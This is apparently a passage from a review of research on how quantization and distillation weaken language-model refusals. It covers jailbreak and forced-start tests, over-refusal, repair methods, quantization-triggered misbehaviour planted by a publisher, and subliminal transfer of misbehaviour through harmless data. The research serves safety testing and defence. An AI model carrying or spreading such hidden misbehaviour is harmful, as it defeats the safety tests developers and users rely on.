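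AWQ gives extra precision to weights that usually receive large inputs, since a large input magnifies any error. It scales these weights up before rounding and scales their inputs down by the same factor. For example, doubling a weight of 0.237 gives 0.474, which rounds to 0.5. Halving the input makes this equivalent to a weight of 0.25, so the error is 0.013, compared with 0.037 if 0.237 were rounded directly to 0.2. Both GPTQ and AWQ need a sample of text, called calibration data, to estimate which inputs are typical.

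K-quants are formats for GGUF files, which many people use to run models on their own computers. The software searches for the scale and offset that best fit each small block of weights, and stores some parts of the model more precisely than others. Q4_K_M, a popular k-quant, stores most weights at about 4 bits and averaged 5.00 bits per weight in Kaya's tests.

All these methods minimise some measure of rounding error. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, write the usual one, for a single layer, as

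E = ‖WX − Q(W)Q(X)‖²

Here W is the layer's weights, X is its inputs and Q is rounding. (If the software rounds only the weights, Q(X) is X.) An error that turns a refusal into an answer counts the same in this formula as an equally large one that replaces a word with a synonym. Calibration data doesn't help much, because it is usually general text with few requests that a chatbot should refuse.

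Wee and colleagues also showed that the smallest error doesn't give the safest model. They made four 4-bit copies of Llama-3.1-8B that differed only in what the software minimised. The copy with the smallest squared error scored lowest on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge, at 57.2%, compared with 62.6% for the original. A copy made using a method designed to protect safety scored 60.1%, although its squared error was about 4% larger.

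### What the audits found

In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) asked whether a developer could skip safety tests on a compressed model if its ordinary answers were still good. The audit covered 51 combinations of model and format, using six models with up to about 7 billion weights in a range of GGUF formats, plus 11 copies made with AWQ or GPTQ. Kadadekar called a copy a hidden danger if its quality fell by no more than 2 percentage points while its refusal rate on harmful requests fell by at least 10 points.

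Nine copies met this definition, with refusal rates 12 to 68 points below the baseline. Seven of them were among the 11 AWQ and GPTQ copies. The worst was a GPTQ copy of Llama-3.2-1B, whose refusal rate fell by 68 points while its score for ordinary quality rose by more than 8. Most GGUF formats did much better. When an AI judge labelled the replies, none of the six Q4_K_M copies had a refusal rate that moved by more than 3 points. None of the six was a hidden danger, although one failed Kadadekar's overall review.

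There are reasons to be cautious about the largest of these numbers. Kadadekar ran the GGUF copies in different software from the AWQ and GPTQ copies. Quality also rose by 8 points after rounding, which is surprising, so something else, such as how the software formatted prompts, may explain part of the gap. Kadadekar counted refusals both by matching phrases and with an AI judge, and the two counts differed by 65 points for one copy of Mistral-7B. The largest drops don't depend on phrase matching, though, since the judge's counts also changed by up to 57 points for AWQ and 51 for GPTQ. A second AI judge relabelled 11,470 of the replies, and every hidden danger kept its status.

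The safest method also depends on the model. *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025) tested compressed copies of two models on 1,067 risky questions. At full precision, Llama-3.1-8B gave safe answers 93.1% of the time and Mistral-7B 84.8%. Of the three 4-bit methods the paper reports for both models, QUIK was the safest for Llama (93.3%) and the least safe for Mistral (76.4%). AWQ was the safest for Mistral (83.1%) but lowered Llama's score by 3.6 points. A 2-bit copy of Llama made with AQLM was safer than a 4-bit copy made with QUIP# (89.0% against 84.4%). An AI judge produced these scores, and it agreed with human raters on 92% of answers.

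The 2025 version of that paper reports 24 settings. Kaya says the audit covered 66 quantized variants, presumably in a later version, and gives the same conclusion, that no method is consistently the safest.

Other audits from 2026 found smaller effects. According to *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026), Prasad and Pal (2026) found that ordinary 4-bit quantization left safety nearly unchanged in most models. Sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, had a larger effect. Kaya cites Prasad and Pal's audit as evidence that some models refused more after quantization.

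Abbas and colleagues tested eight models, each with fewer than 2 billion weights, in a 4-bit format called NF4. On 520 harmful requests, refusal rates fell significantly for four models, by 4.0 to 18.5 points, and changed by at most 1.2 points for the other four. SmolLM2-1.7B had the largest drop, although at 8 bits it refused 10.2 points more often than the unquantized original. No model's score changed significantly on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model prefers true answers to popular misconceptions.

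Llama-3.2-1B was among the four models that barely changed. Its NF4 copy failed to refuse only 0.4 points more often than the original. In Kadadekar's audit, the AWQ and GPTQ copies of the same model refused requests from the same benchmark more than 60 points less often than the original. All of these are 4-bit copies, so a claim that 4-bit quantization is safe or unsafe for this model means little unless it names the format.

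#### How much depends on the measuring

Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers count refusals. Many use a program that searches each reply for phrases such as "I cannot". Abbas and colleagues compared a common version of this program with human labels and found that it caught only a third of the refusals. It missed those from one model family because that family's replies use curved apostrophes. The sample deliberately included known problems of this kind, but the program still caught only 60% of refusals in the rest of the sample.

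After correcting for such errors, they estimated that 4-bit quantization raised harmful compliance by 2.6 points on average across the eight models. A repaired version of the phrase search recorded a larger change, a 4.7-point drop in refusals, partly because of miscounting and partly because some refusals were replaced by replies that were neither refusals nor harmful. The correction is based on 100 replies, on which the two human annotators agreed only moderately, so the 2.6-point estimate is rough.

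The choice of scoring rule can change whether quantization appears to help or hurt. On a test where models choose between correct and hallucinated answers, quantizing SmolLM2-1.7B appeared to raise accuracy by 9.8 points under one scoring rule and lower it by 13.6 points under another, on the same questions. Most evidence on quantization and honesty comes from multiple-choice tests like this one, so that evidence is weak.

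### Testing whether the rounding error is the cause

The audits don't explain why some copies change and others don't. Safety training may be so fragile that any disturbance of the weights as large as 4-bit rounding would weaken it, or the particular pattern of rounding errors may matter. Researchers could test this by disturbing the weights in some other way and comparing the results.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, compared rounding with random noise. Rounding the weights of Llama-3-8B to 4 bits raised the attack success rate on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, from 10.7% to 21.0%. Mild random noise raised it only to 14.7%, although the noise did more damage to the model's general ability to predict text. This suggests that rounding weakens refusal more than its effect on general ability would imply, but the researchers didn't match the size of the noise to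 that of the rounding errors.

Kaya did match them, in a study of three models with tests planned in advance. The study tested each model in two conditions. In the free start, the model received a jailbreak prompt and wrote its reply from the beginning. In the forced start, it received a harmful request and the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, then continued from there. The forced start measures how readily a model keeps complying after a compliant opening.

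The 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied with jailbreak prompts 10.3 percentage points less often than the original, but showed no change in the forced-start test. The copy also refused 15.2% of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, up from 9.5%, so it hadn't become better at recognising harm.

Qwen2.5-3B moved in the opposite direction. With a forced start, its 4-bit copy produced harmful content for 24.2% of 562 requests, compared with 18.0% for the original, but with a free start it showed no significant change. Kaya's own labels gave a larger forced-start increase of 19.4 percentage points (uncertainty range 6 to 33), largely because the AI judge missed replies that had begun to comply when they hit the length limit. The 4-bit copy of Qwen3-4B showed no significant change with either start, and neither did the 8-bit copies of any of the three models.

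To test the cause, Kaya calculated the rounding error E for every weight and then built altered models with errors of the same overall size. Kaya shuffled the real errors within each group of 64 weights in some models and replaced them with random noise in others. If any disturbance of that size made Qwen2.5-3B more compliant, these models should have been more compliant too, but on average they weren't. Compliance changed by an average of +0.4 points across six such versions of Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 points across six versions of Llama-3.2-3B.

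Kaya then kept the real pattern of errors but varied its strength. Each new model had the weights W + aE, where W is the original weights and E is the error added by 4-bit quantization, so a = 0 gives the original model and a = 1 gives the 4-bit copy. Harmful continuations by Qwen2.5-3B rose by 2.7 points at half strength and 10.7 at double strength, while compliance by Llama-3.2-3B fell by 5.8 and 17.8 points, respectively. Reversing the error (a = −1) appeared to reverse the effects. Harmful continuations by Qwen2.5-3B fell by 3.0 points and compliance by Llama-3.2-3B rose by 3.7, though neither change was statistically significant on its own.

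The behaviour therefore changed almost in proportion to one specific error. A random change to billions of weights is about as likely to strengthen refusal as to weaken it, so the effects of many random changes average out. A particular 4-bit copy has only one set of errors, which can either strengthen or weaken refusal.

The case is stronger for Qwen2.5-3B than for Llama-3.2-3B. The six random versions of Llama-3.2-3B ranged from −7.3 to +6.5 points, and the three shuffled ones averaged −4.8, almost half the real effect. Some of Llama's fall in compliance may therefore come from the size of the errors or their distribution within each group, rather than their exact arrangement.

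### Why bits and quality are poor guides to safety

If the exact errors matter, two copies with the same number of bits can behave differently, and Kaya's comparison of formats shows such differences for both models. The table gives the forced-start result for Qwen2.5-3B and the free-start result for Llama-3.2-3B, in percentage points. Quality loss measures how much worse a copy is than the original at predicting the original's replies to harmless prompts. A loss of 0.144 means the copy gives each token about 13% less probability than the original does. Changes of less than 3 points could be due to chance.

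| Format | Bits per weight | Qwen2.5-3B: quality loss | Qwen2.5-3B: change in harmful continuations | Llama-3.2-3B: quality loss | Llama-3.2-3B: change in compliance with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 8.50 | 0.000 | +0.7 | 0.000 | −1.3 |
| Round-to-nearest | 4.50 | 0.144 | +6.2 | 0.038 | −10.3 |
| AWQ | 4.50 | 0.080 | +4.8 | 0.032 | +1.0 |
| GPTQ | 4.50 | copy failed | not tested | 0.043 | −5.2 |
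| MXFP4 | 4.25 | 0.265 | −0.7 | 0.069 | −16.0 |
| Q4_K_M | 5.00 | not comparable | −1.2 | not comparable | +2.5 |

MXFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format, reduced quality the most in both models. It had no clear effect on Qwen2.5-3B's harmful continuations but had the largest effect on Llama-3.2-3B's compliance. Q4_K_M affected neither model. Its extra half bit doesn't explain this on its own, because a round-to-nearest copy of Qwen2.5-3B that also used 5.00 bits still produced 4.1 points more harmful continuations.

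A quality check can also miss a change. The half-strength version of Llama-3.2-3B lost only 0.005 on the quality measure, probably too little for a developer to detect, but its compliance fell by 5.8 points. Kadadekar found the same problem across six models. Copies with better quality scores tended to refuse more in three of the models and less in the other three. A rule based on the first three would approve the wrong copies of the others.

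One likely reason is that quality scores are averages over thousands of ordinary words, while a refusal can depend on only a few. A quantized copy can predict nearly every word as well as the original and still differ on the few that determine whether it refuses or complies.

Knowing the model and the quantization method isn't enough to identify a risky copy. Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ copies of Llama-3.2-3B had refusal rates on harmful requests 23 and 21 points below the baseline. Kaya's AWQ copy of the same model showed no clear change on jailbreak prompts, and the GPTQ copy complied with them less often. The two audits used different software and prompts, so the results don't contradict each other, but someone who downloads "Llama-3.2-3B, GPTQ, 4-bit" can't tell from the name which result applies. Q4_K_M has the best record, with little change in either audit, but one of Kadadekar's six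 copies still failed. Nobody has explained why Q4_K_M does better.

Individual users would be unable to tell most such changes from ordinary randomness. When Kaya ran the original models twice with random word choice, the judge's verdict differed between runs on 15% of prompts for Qwen2.5-3B and 19% for Llama-3.2-3B. The verdict differed between the originals and their 4-bit copies on 18% and 19% of prompts, respectively.

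Abbas and colleagues found that in LLM.int8(), a common 8-bit format, a model's answer can also depend on which other requests are processed in the same batch. In each of six models, rearranging the batches changed at least 57% as many answers as quantizing the model had. A service that used this format could therefore give a user different answers to the same question depending on what other people were asking.

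### What happens inside the model

A chatbot writes its reply one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it, so a reply that opens with an apology and a refusal usually continues to refuse. Kaya draws on Qi and colleagues (2025), who found that refusal is concentrated in a reply's first few tokens, and Arditi and colleagues (2024), who found that it depends on a single direction in the model's activations.

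Activations are the intermediate numbers that a model computes as it runs. A direction is one combination of them, and the value of this one tends to be high for requests the model will refuse and low for requests it will answer. Removing the direction makes the model refuse much less. In tests by Kharinaev and colleagues, altering Llama-3.1-8B in this way lowered its share of safe answers from 93.1% to 63.3%.

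Kadadekar's observations of the dangerous copies are consistent with the first tokens being important. Safety-trained models tend to open their refusals with the same few phrases. In the GPTQ copy of Llama-3.2-1B, the share of refusals with the most common opening fell by 34 percentage points, and the average refusal grew by 68 tokens. Copies that lost their standard openings also tended to refuse less.

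Examining the refusal direction has not worked as a way to find dangerous copies without testing their behaviour. Kadadekar compared the direction before and after quantization in the AWQ and GPTQ copies, using a similarity measure on which 1 means identical. Every copy scored above 0.97, including those that had lost most of their refusals. Kadadekar also identified the neurons that respond most differently to harmful and harmless prompts. Quantization caused 1.39 times as much rounding error in these neurons as in others, but the ratio was about the same in safe and dangerous copies, so it doesn't explain why only some became dangerous.

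Kaya looked at the reading on the dial instead. In the forced start, the reading for the 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B was 0.80 lower than the original's, as expected of a model that had become more compliant. But the readings for the MXFP4 copy and one of the random-noise versions were also lower, by 0.61 and 0.66, though neither complied more. In the free start, the 4-bit copy's reading fell further, by 1.42, but its behaviour didn't change. For Llama-3.2-3B, the version with double-strength errors had the largest change in behaviour, but its reading moved in the wrong direction.

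A plausible explanation is that these probes measure averages, while behaviour changes only for requests near the line between refusing and answering. A slight drop in every reading doesn't affect a request that the model would have refused by a wide margin. Other work that Kaya cites supports this. Wu and colleagues (2026) found in sixteen models that quantization shrinks the margins by which models make decisions, and Razan and Shivam (2026) found that the refusals that break are those that were weakest in the original model. A probe would therefore need to measure how many requests are near the line, as well as how far the average has moved.

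Kadadekar had more success with an index based on changes in the opening phrases and length of refusals. The index flagged all nine hidden dangers and one borderline case while clearing 23 of the 45 compressed copies. Kadadekar set its thresholds on the same copies, so it may do worse on new ones. Using the index also requires collecting a copy's replies to harmful prompts, which is already much of the work of a safety test.

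### Repairing a compressed model

Some of the damage can be undone cheaply, though most repair methods have a cost that their headline results don't show.

In *Q-resafe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repair a model's safety after compression. They give the same prompts to the original model and the compressed copy, then train the copy to prefer the original's answers to its own, changing only the weights that matter most for safety. In a 4-bit copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat made with QLoRA, this reduced the attack success rate from about 42% to 2.4%, close to the original's 0.3%. The repair took 1.2 hours on a GPU. Ordinary preference training with the same data was equally effective but took 3.8 hours.

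It isn't clear how much of the repaired damage came from quantization. QLoRA also trains the model further, which can weaken safety by itself, and an 8-bit copy made the same way had an attack success rate of 41.7%, almost as high as the 4-bit copy's. Chen and colleagues report a rate of 42.4% for AWQ, which involves no further training. But they measured it with altered sampling settings, under which the full-precision original scored 25.1%, so the increase due to AWQ was about 17 points.

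For AWQ, Q-resafe brought the rate back to 25.0% by leaving the most safety-relevant weights at 16 bits. If it kept 60% of all weights at 16 bits, the default in the Q-resafe experiments, the model would average 11.2 bits per weight and lose most of the memory saving. Wee and colleagues raise a similar objection.

#### Putting safety into the objective

Wee and colleagues change what the software minimises. Their method compares the compressed copy with two full-precision models: the safety-trained one, whose predictions they call p_FT, and the base model from before that training, p_PT. With p_Q for the copy's predictions, the new objective is

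L = KL(p_FT ‖ p_Q) − α · KL(p_PT ‖ p_Q)

KL is a standard measure of how far apart two sets of predictions are. Minimising L pulls the copy towards the safety-trained model and pushes it away from the base model, and α sets the strength of the push. The push applies only to the 500 tokens on which those two models disagree most, because safety training made the biggest difference there.

With both weights and activations at 4 bits, Llama-3.1-8B scored 60.1% on SafetyBench using this method, compared with 57.5% using the best standard method. The improvement recovered about half of the loss from quantization. For Qwen2-7B the gain was only 0.3 points. Compressing a 7-billion-parameter model took 26 minutes instead of 22, and the method needs the base model, which a developer has but a third party may not.

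SafetyBench is a poor measure of refusal. Kharinaev and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B scored 73.9% on it both with and without its refusal direction. Wee and colleagues also report better resistance to harmful requests for Qwen2-7B, which is more relevant. Their 60.1% score also comes from the best of several settings they tried, with α at 0.75. The score was 58.1% with α at 0.5 and 59.0% with α at 1.0.

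#### Strengthening a model before or during rounding

A developer can also prepare the model before quantizing it. Liu and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B about 19 minutes of extra safety training, which lowered the 4-bit copy's attack success rate on HarmBench from 21.0% to 9.0%. They then added a two-and-a-half-minute refinement that adjusts the model to withstand small random changes to its weights. This left the HarmBench figure at 9.0% but improved results on two other measures. Most of the gain therefore came from ordinary safety training. Over the two stages, the 4-bit copy's average accuracy on general tasks fell from 65.3% to 62.2%.

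Companies often fine-tune a model, or train it further for a particular task, and this can weaken its refusals. *Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses the rounding step in quantization to repair this damage. It chooses rounding settings that keep the activations for harmless requests nearly the same and move those for harmful requests back towards the region where the model refuses. After fine-tuning on data that included 5% harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to 40.4% of test requests. Q-realign reduced this to 7.9%, and accuracy on the fine-tuning task fell by less than a point. Repairing a model of this size takes about 40 minutes on one consumer graphics card.

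This result is for 8-bit weights and activations, so it doesn't show that the method can prevent losses at 4 bits. It does show that someone can design quantization to make a model refuse more. Any resulting over-refusal wouldn't show up in the harmful-answer rate or task accuracy.

### From open models to commercial tiers

All the results above come from models with fewer than 10 billion weights. Rounding might affect larger models less, but size wasn't reliable protection within this range: SmolLM2-1.7B lost more of its safety behaviour than the two smaller SmolLM2 models. AI judges labelled most of the replies, and they make mistakes. In one of Kaya's tests, the judge found harm in 21% of replies, while Kaya found it in 38%. Most of the tests also use single requests, many of them only in English. They provide little evidence about prompt injection or whether a model working on a computer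 stays within its instructions, which matter more to many paying customers.

A safety score that a developer published for the original model doesn't apply to a 4-bit file that someone else made from it. Researchers have also shown that a publisher can deliberately prepare a model that behaves well at full precision and badly once quantized, which is another reason to test the quantized file itself.

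Commercial providers may quantize their models differently from the way Kaya's study did. Some, for example, train a model to work at low precision from the start, and the study did not cover such methods. There is no public evidence of what precision the large closed services use, on cheap or expensive tiers. Outside auditors can try to identify which model a provider is serving, but for a closed model they have no full-precision original to compare it with.

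The developer has the original model, and the comparison isn't expensive. Kaya's logged experiments took about 108 hours in total on one Apple M2 Pro computer with 16 GB of memory. Kadadekar's whole audit took roughly 150 GPU hours and $25 in fees for the second AI judge. Testing a much larger model would cost more, but still very little compared with serving it to millions of people.

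## What distillation does to safety behaviour in controlled tests

Unlike a quantized copy, which starts from the original model's safety-trained weights, a distilled student has different weights and learns from the teacher only through training examples. In most published experiments, the student complied with more harmful requests after distillation than before. But most of these students were small chat models that already refused such requests, and further training of almost any kind can weaken refusals. The best control so far suggests that this effect accounts for much of the increase, but not all of it.

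### What the student learns from

In the simplest kind of distillation, a developer sends prompts to the teacher, collects the answers and trains the student to write the same text. This works even when the developer can reach the teacher only through a paid service. For each answer, training reduces the loss

L = −Σ log q(yₜ)

where yₜ is the token at position t in the teacher's answer and q(yₜ) is the probability the student gives it after reading the prompt and the earlier tokens.

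A developer that has the teacher's weights can also use the probability p(v) that the teacher gives to every possible next token v. At each position, the student then minimises

L = Σ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)]

Wee and colleagues used this same KL measure to keep a compressed model close to its original. In a variant called on-policy distillation, the student generates the text and the teacher supplies the probabilities, so the training covers the student's own mistakes.

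Suppose the training set contains a harmful request. The teacher gives a probability of 0.95 to a first token that starts a refusal and 0.05 to one that starts a compliant answer, while the student gives them 0.6 and 0.4. If the student trains on the teacher's text, which starts with the refusal token, this token adds −log 0.6, or 0.51, to the loss. If it trains on the teacher's probabilities, the token adds 0.33. In both cases, the student can lower its loss by making a refusal more likely.

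If the training set has no harmful requests, the loss has no term for how the student responds to them. A student that never refused harmful requests will probably not start. One that already refused them may do so more or less often after training, because the loss penalises neither change.

### Harmless examples only

Someone who copies a model for its skills has little reason to ask it harmful questions, so Jahan and Sun (2025) used ordinary ones in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*. They collected answers to 25,000 medical questions from Meditron-7B, a medical model, and trained a Llama-3 8B model on them for about $12. They then gave 50 dangerous or unethical medical requests to Meditron, the copy and the untuned Llama model. A safety classifier judged 43 of the copy's answers unsafe, compared with 33 of Meditron's and 23 of the untuned model's.

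The teacher, Meditron, did worse than the model the student started from, so this result does not show a safe teacher failing to pass on its safety. On 5,000 machine-written prompts, Meditron did no better than that starting model (48.9% unsafe against 47.7%), while the student was unsafe on 65.3%. Of the 50 requests, the student was unsafe on all those where the teacher was unsafe, and on ten more.

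The untuned model failed to refuse 78% of the requests, so it had little safety to lose. The labels are also doubtful. Jahan and Sun report that Meditron refused 86% of the requests but gave unsafe answers to 66%, so at least half of its answers must have been labelled both refusals and unsafe.

Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, used students that already had safety training. They distilled Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 7 to 9 billion weights into models from the same families with 2 to 3 billion, using a public set of about 15,000 everyday instructions. As in most of these experiments, they trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and left the student's original weights unchanged. Attack success rates rose for all three students on HarmBench and on SORRY-Bench, another collection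 of harmful requests.

The size of the rise depended on whether the training examples included the special markers that normally show a chatbot where the user's turn ends and its own begins. Gemma's attack success rate on SORRY-Bench rose by 35.3 percentage points with the markers and by 3.1 when the same examples came as plain text. Llama's rate on HarmBench rose by 27.6 points with the markers and by 17.6 without them. If only the teacher or only the student used the markers, no rate for Llama or Gemma rose by more than 2.3 points.

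Budathoki and colleagues suggest that a safety-trained model links its refusals to these markers, and that training on thousands of harmless answers in the same format weakens the link. Their measurements of the refusal direction fit this. On a similarity scale where 1 means unchanged, the direction scored between 0.53 and 0.75 after training with markers and at least 0.97 after training without them. Kadadekar's quantized copies all scored above 0.97, so distillation with markers seems to alter the model more than quantization does. As with those copies, a high score doesn't guarantee safety, since the Llama student trained on plain text scored 0.97 and still had the 17.6-point rise.

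### Refusals in the training data

The obvious remedy is to add harmful requests and the teacher's safe answers to the training data. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, with OpenAI's o1-mini as the teacher. They gave it about 28,000 unsafe prompts in ten languages and trained three student models on its answers. They tested the students on 3,150 other harmful prompts, some in languages missing from the training set.

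The teacher's attack success rate on the test was 3.1%. Gemma-2-2B rose from 5.0% to an average of 19.7% across several training runs. Qwen3-8B rose from 5.7% to 8.6%. Llama-3-8B went from 12.5% to 13.9% in one run, a change small enough to be due to chance. Some of Qwen's increase may reflect better command of Swahili. Before training, 87% of its Swahili answers were irrelevant or unintelligible. After training, that share fell, and the share of unsafe answers rose by about the same amount.

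o1-mini often did something more subtle than refuse. It would discuss a contentious piece of history carefully, for example, or play a role without giving anything dangerous away. An AI judge classed 57% of its answers as simple refusals and 33% as these "boundary" cases. When Zhang and colleagues trained on the simple refusals alone, Llama's attack success rate fell to 5.9% and Qwen's to 4.0%, both below their starting points. Gemma's still rose, but only to 12.0%.

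Engaging with sensitive requests may be easier for a student model to learn than judging where to stop. The experiment can't establish this, because it also shrank the training set by more than 40%, and Zhang and colleagues didn't try removing the same number of answers at random. OpenAI has moved from refusals towards safe-completions, which are boundary answers by design. If this explanation is right, a flagship trained that way could be a worse source of safety examples for a small model.

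A developer can also choose a teacher that refuses every request, even harmless ones. Li, An and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSteer*, made one by adding the refusal direction to a model's activations. They used the unaltered model as the student and trained it on its own answers to just 100 harmful prompts, with a loss that covered only the 50 tokens most closely associated with refusing. Averaged over seven tests, the attack success rate fell from 4.6% to 1.5% for Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 3.75% to 3.54% for Llama-3-8B.

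Such a teacher could make the student refuse harmless requests, and the main results don't include a test for this. The share of ordinary instructions where Qwen's answers beat a weak reference model's fell only from 96% to 94%, which is mildly reassuring. *SafeSteer* doesn't make a model cheaper, since the teacher and student are the same size. It shows that distillation can pass refusals from teacher to student, and a developer could apply the method to a small model after building one.

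Safety that a student gets from a teacher might also survive further training better. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) gives an example based on a single request, for help tampering with a truck's exhaust. Two students of the same size went through further training on school mathematics. Afterwards, the one distilled from a teacher that had learned safety during its initial training still refused the request, while the other began to comply.

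### Copying the teacher's reasoning

Many small reasoning models learn from the long written reasoning of a larger model. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared four such models, distilled by DeepSeek and ranging from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, with ordinary chat models of similar size and family. On one set of harmful prompts, the chat models responded safely to 80% and the distilled models to 20%.

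Other properties moved in both directions:

| Behaviour | Chat models | Distilled reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| Reveals private details from the prompt, after examples of declining to | 22.4% | 5.1% |
| Reveals private details from the prompt, after examples of revealing them | 96.5% | 49.7% |
| Gives a stereotyped answer to a neutral prompt | 4.9% | 10.5% |
| Refuses a harmless question about right and wrong | 0.5% | 32.0% |
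| Declines a question about events after its training data ends | 24.5% | 8.2% |

The distilled models leaked less private information, but they stereotyped more and refused far more harmless moral questions. They were also more likely to answer questions about events they couldn't have known about, which is a failure of honesty. Privacy tests alone would have suggested that distillation made these models safer.

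It's less clear that distillation caused the differences. A chat model of matching size isn't necessarily the model the student started from. If DeepSeek began with versions that had never had safety training, the fall from 80% to 20% would reflect that missing training rather than any effect of distillation. A buyer would get the same unsafe model in either case, but the remedies differ.

#### Reasoning about safety

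In deliberative alignment, a developer distils reasoning about safety. The teacher model receives a request and the relevant written policy, reasons about how the policy applies, and then answers. A filter discards unsafe results. The student model trains on the remaining requests, reasoning and answers, but not the policy text, so that it learns to apply the policy without being given it.

In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) tested distillation with seven teachers and six students. The larger teachers gave fewer harmful answers to the training prompts, but their students weren't consistently safer than those of smaller teachers. Training on reasoning from a 1.5-billion-weight teacher also cut a 14-billion-weight student's general test scores by about half.

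The students' unsafe answers seemed to come from behaviour that predated the training. When Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight answers to a prompt that a student had failed, often more than half were safe. The unsafe ones stayed closer to what the student would have written before training. Attack success rates fell by 28% to 35% in relative terms when the researchers chose the answer whose internal activations least resembled those of the student before training. But this method requires generating eight answers for every one delivered, which would cancel much of the saving from using a small model.

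#### Letting the student write its own examples

In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) train the student on its own responses instead of an outside teacher's. For harmful prompts, they tell the student that the prompt is harmful and that it should refuse, then record its reasoning and answer. They filter out unsafe responses and train the student to give the remaining ones without the hint. For harmless prompts, they train it on its normal answers.

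*THINKSAFE* compared training on the student's own examples with training on SafeChain, a data set in which a larger teacher had answered the same prompts. Training on SafeChain raised the share of harmful answers from Qwen3-4B on the StrongREJECT test from 8.3% to 41.2%. For the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, SafeChain raised the share from 66.5% to 72.8%, while the student's own examples lowered it to 33.9%. STAR-1, another set of teacher-written examples, lowered it nearly as far, to 38.0%, but raised over-refusal from 5.2% to 22.4%, compared with 6.4% after training on the student's own examples.

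Lee and colleagues explain the advantage with a short piece of mathematics. Let p be the student's distribution over answers before training, α the share of its answers that pass the safety filter, and p⁺ the distribution of those that pass. For any set of training answers r that all pass the filter,

KL(r ‖ p) = −log α + KL(r ‖ p⁺)

The left side measures how far the training answers are from what the student would have written. The first term on the right is the minimum distance created by allowing only safe answers. If a third of the student's answers count as safe, this term is −log ⅓, or about 1.1. The second term is zero only when the training answers have the same distribution as the student's own safe answers. An outside teacher's answers normally don't, so training on them moves the student further from its previous behaviour than safety requires. The hint to refuse also adds some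 distance, and a small distance doesn't guarantee good behaviour. The formula therefore supports the method but doesn't prove that it will work better.

### Is the teacher to blame?

Neither Jahan and Sun nor Zhang and colleagues included the control needed to tell whether distillation itself weakens safety: a second student given the same prompts and the same amount of training, but with answers that didn't come from a teacher. Zhang and colleagues did rule out adapters as the explanation, because Gemma's attack success rate still reached 19.8% when they trained all of its weights instead.

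Budathoki and colleagues come closest to using the right control for harmful requests. Their distilled students learned equally from the data set's human-written answers and the teacher's probabilities, while their control students learned only from the human-written answers. The table gives attack success rates, in per cent, for training with chat markers.

| Student | Test | Before training | Human-written answers only | With a teacher |
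|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | HarmBench | 12.2 | 22.5 | 39.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 28.7 | 30.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | HarmBench | 11.6 | 13.3 | 19.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 53.2 | 51.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | HarmBench | 17.7 | 31.9 | 30.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 41.7 | 41.0 |

In four of the six rows, the teacher made a difference of about two points or less. Gemma's 35-point rise on SORRY-Bench also happened without a teacher. On HarmBench, however, the teacher added 17 points for Llama and 6 for Gemma. Without chat markers, the teacher again made Llama much less safe on HarmBench (29.8%, against 12.2% for the control), but it left Gemma safer than the control on both tests. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore explains much of the damage, and the teacher sometimes adds to it and sometimes reduces it.

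*What the Abstention Option Measures* (2026) used the same kind of control for questions that invite a stereotyped answer but let the model decline to choose. Where the original model reliably declined, control students trained on human answers gave stereotyped answers more often than the original, and distilled students did so more often still. This suggests that the teacher caused some harm, though to a different safety property.

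König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, removed the teacher's influence in another way, by using an identical copy of the student as the teacher. They trained the student on the copy's answers to up to 1,000 harmless prompts. Afterwards, Llama-2-7B complied with 2 of 100 jailbreak prompts instead of 1, and Qwen2.5-7B with 6 instead of 4. Changes that small could easily be due to chance.

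This agrees with the formula from Lee and colleagues. Training changes the student a good deal when the text is unfamiliar, whether a teacher or a person wrote it, and hardly at all when the student could have written the text itself. The comparison across studies is rough because König and colleagues also used far fewer examples than Budathoki and colleagues. If the pattern holds, a developer could distil with little loss of safety by keeping the examples close to the student's own style, or by mixing in the student's own refusals.

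A developer can also distil first and do the safety training last. This may well be the usual order for commercial models, but none of these experiments tests it on a model without earlier safety training. The results therefore apply most directly to people who distil something new into a finished open model.

### Flaws that pass through harmless text

Subliminal learning is an exception to the argument that safety passes on only through relevant examples. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the basic experiment, which Cloud and colleagues published in 2025. They gave a teacher model a trait, such as a love of cats, and had it respond to unrelated prompts. A student model trained on those responses then showed the trait when asked about it, even when the responses were lists of numbers.

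The usual explanation is that the teacher and student started from the same weights. The change to the weights that gives the teacher its trait also shifts its other outputs slightly, and a student with the same starting weights reproduces those shifts most easily by making the same change. A student can also acquire misbehaviour this way. As *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out, this could happen with a data set that contains nothing unsafe, so inspecting the data wouldn't reveal the problem.

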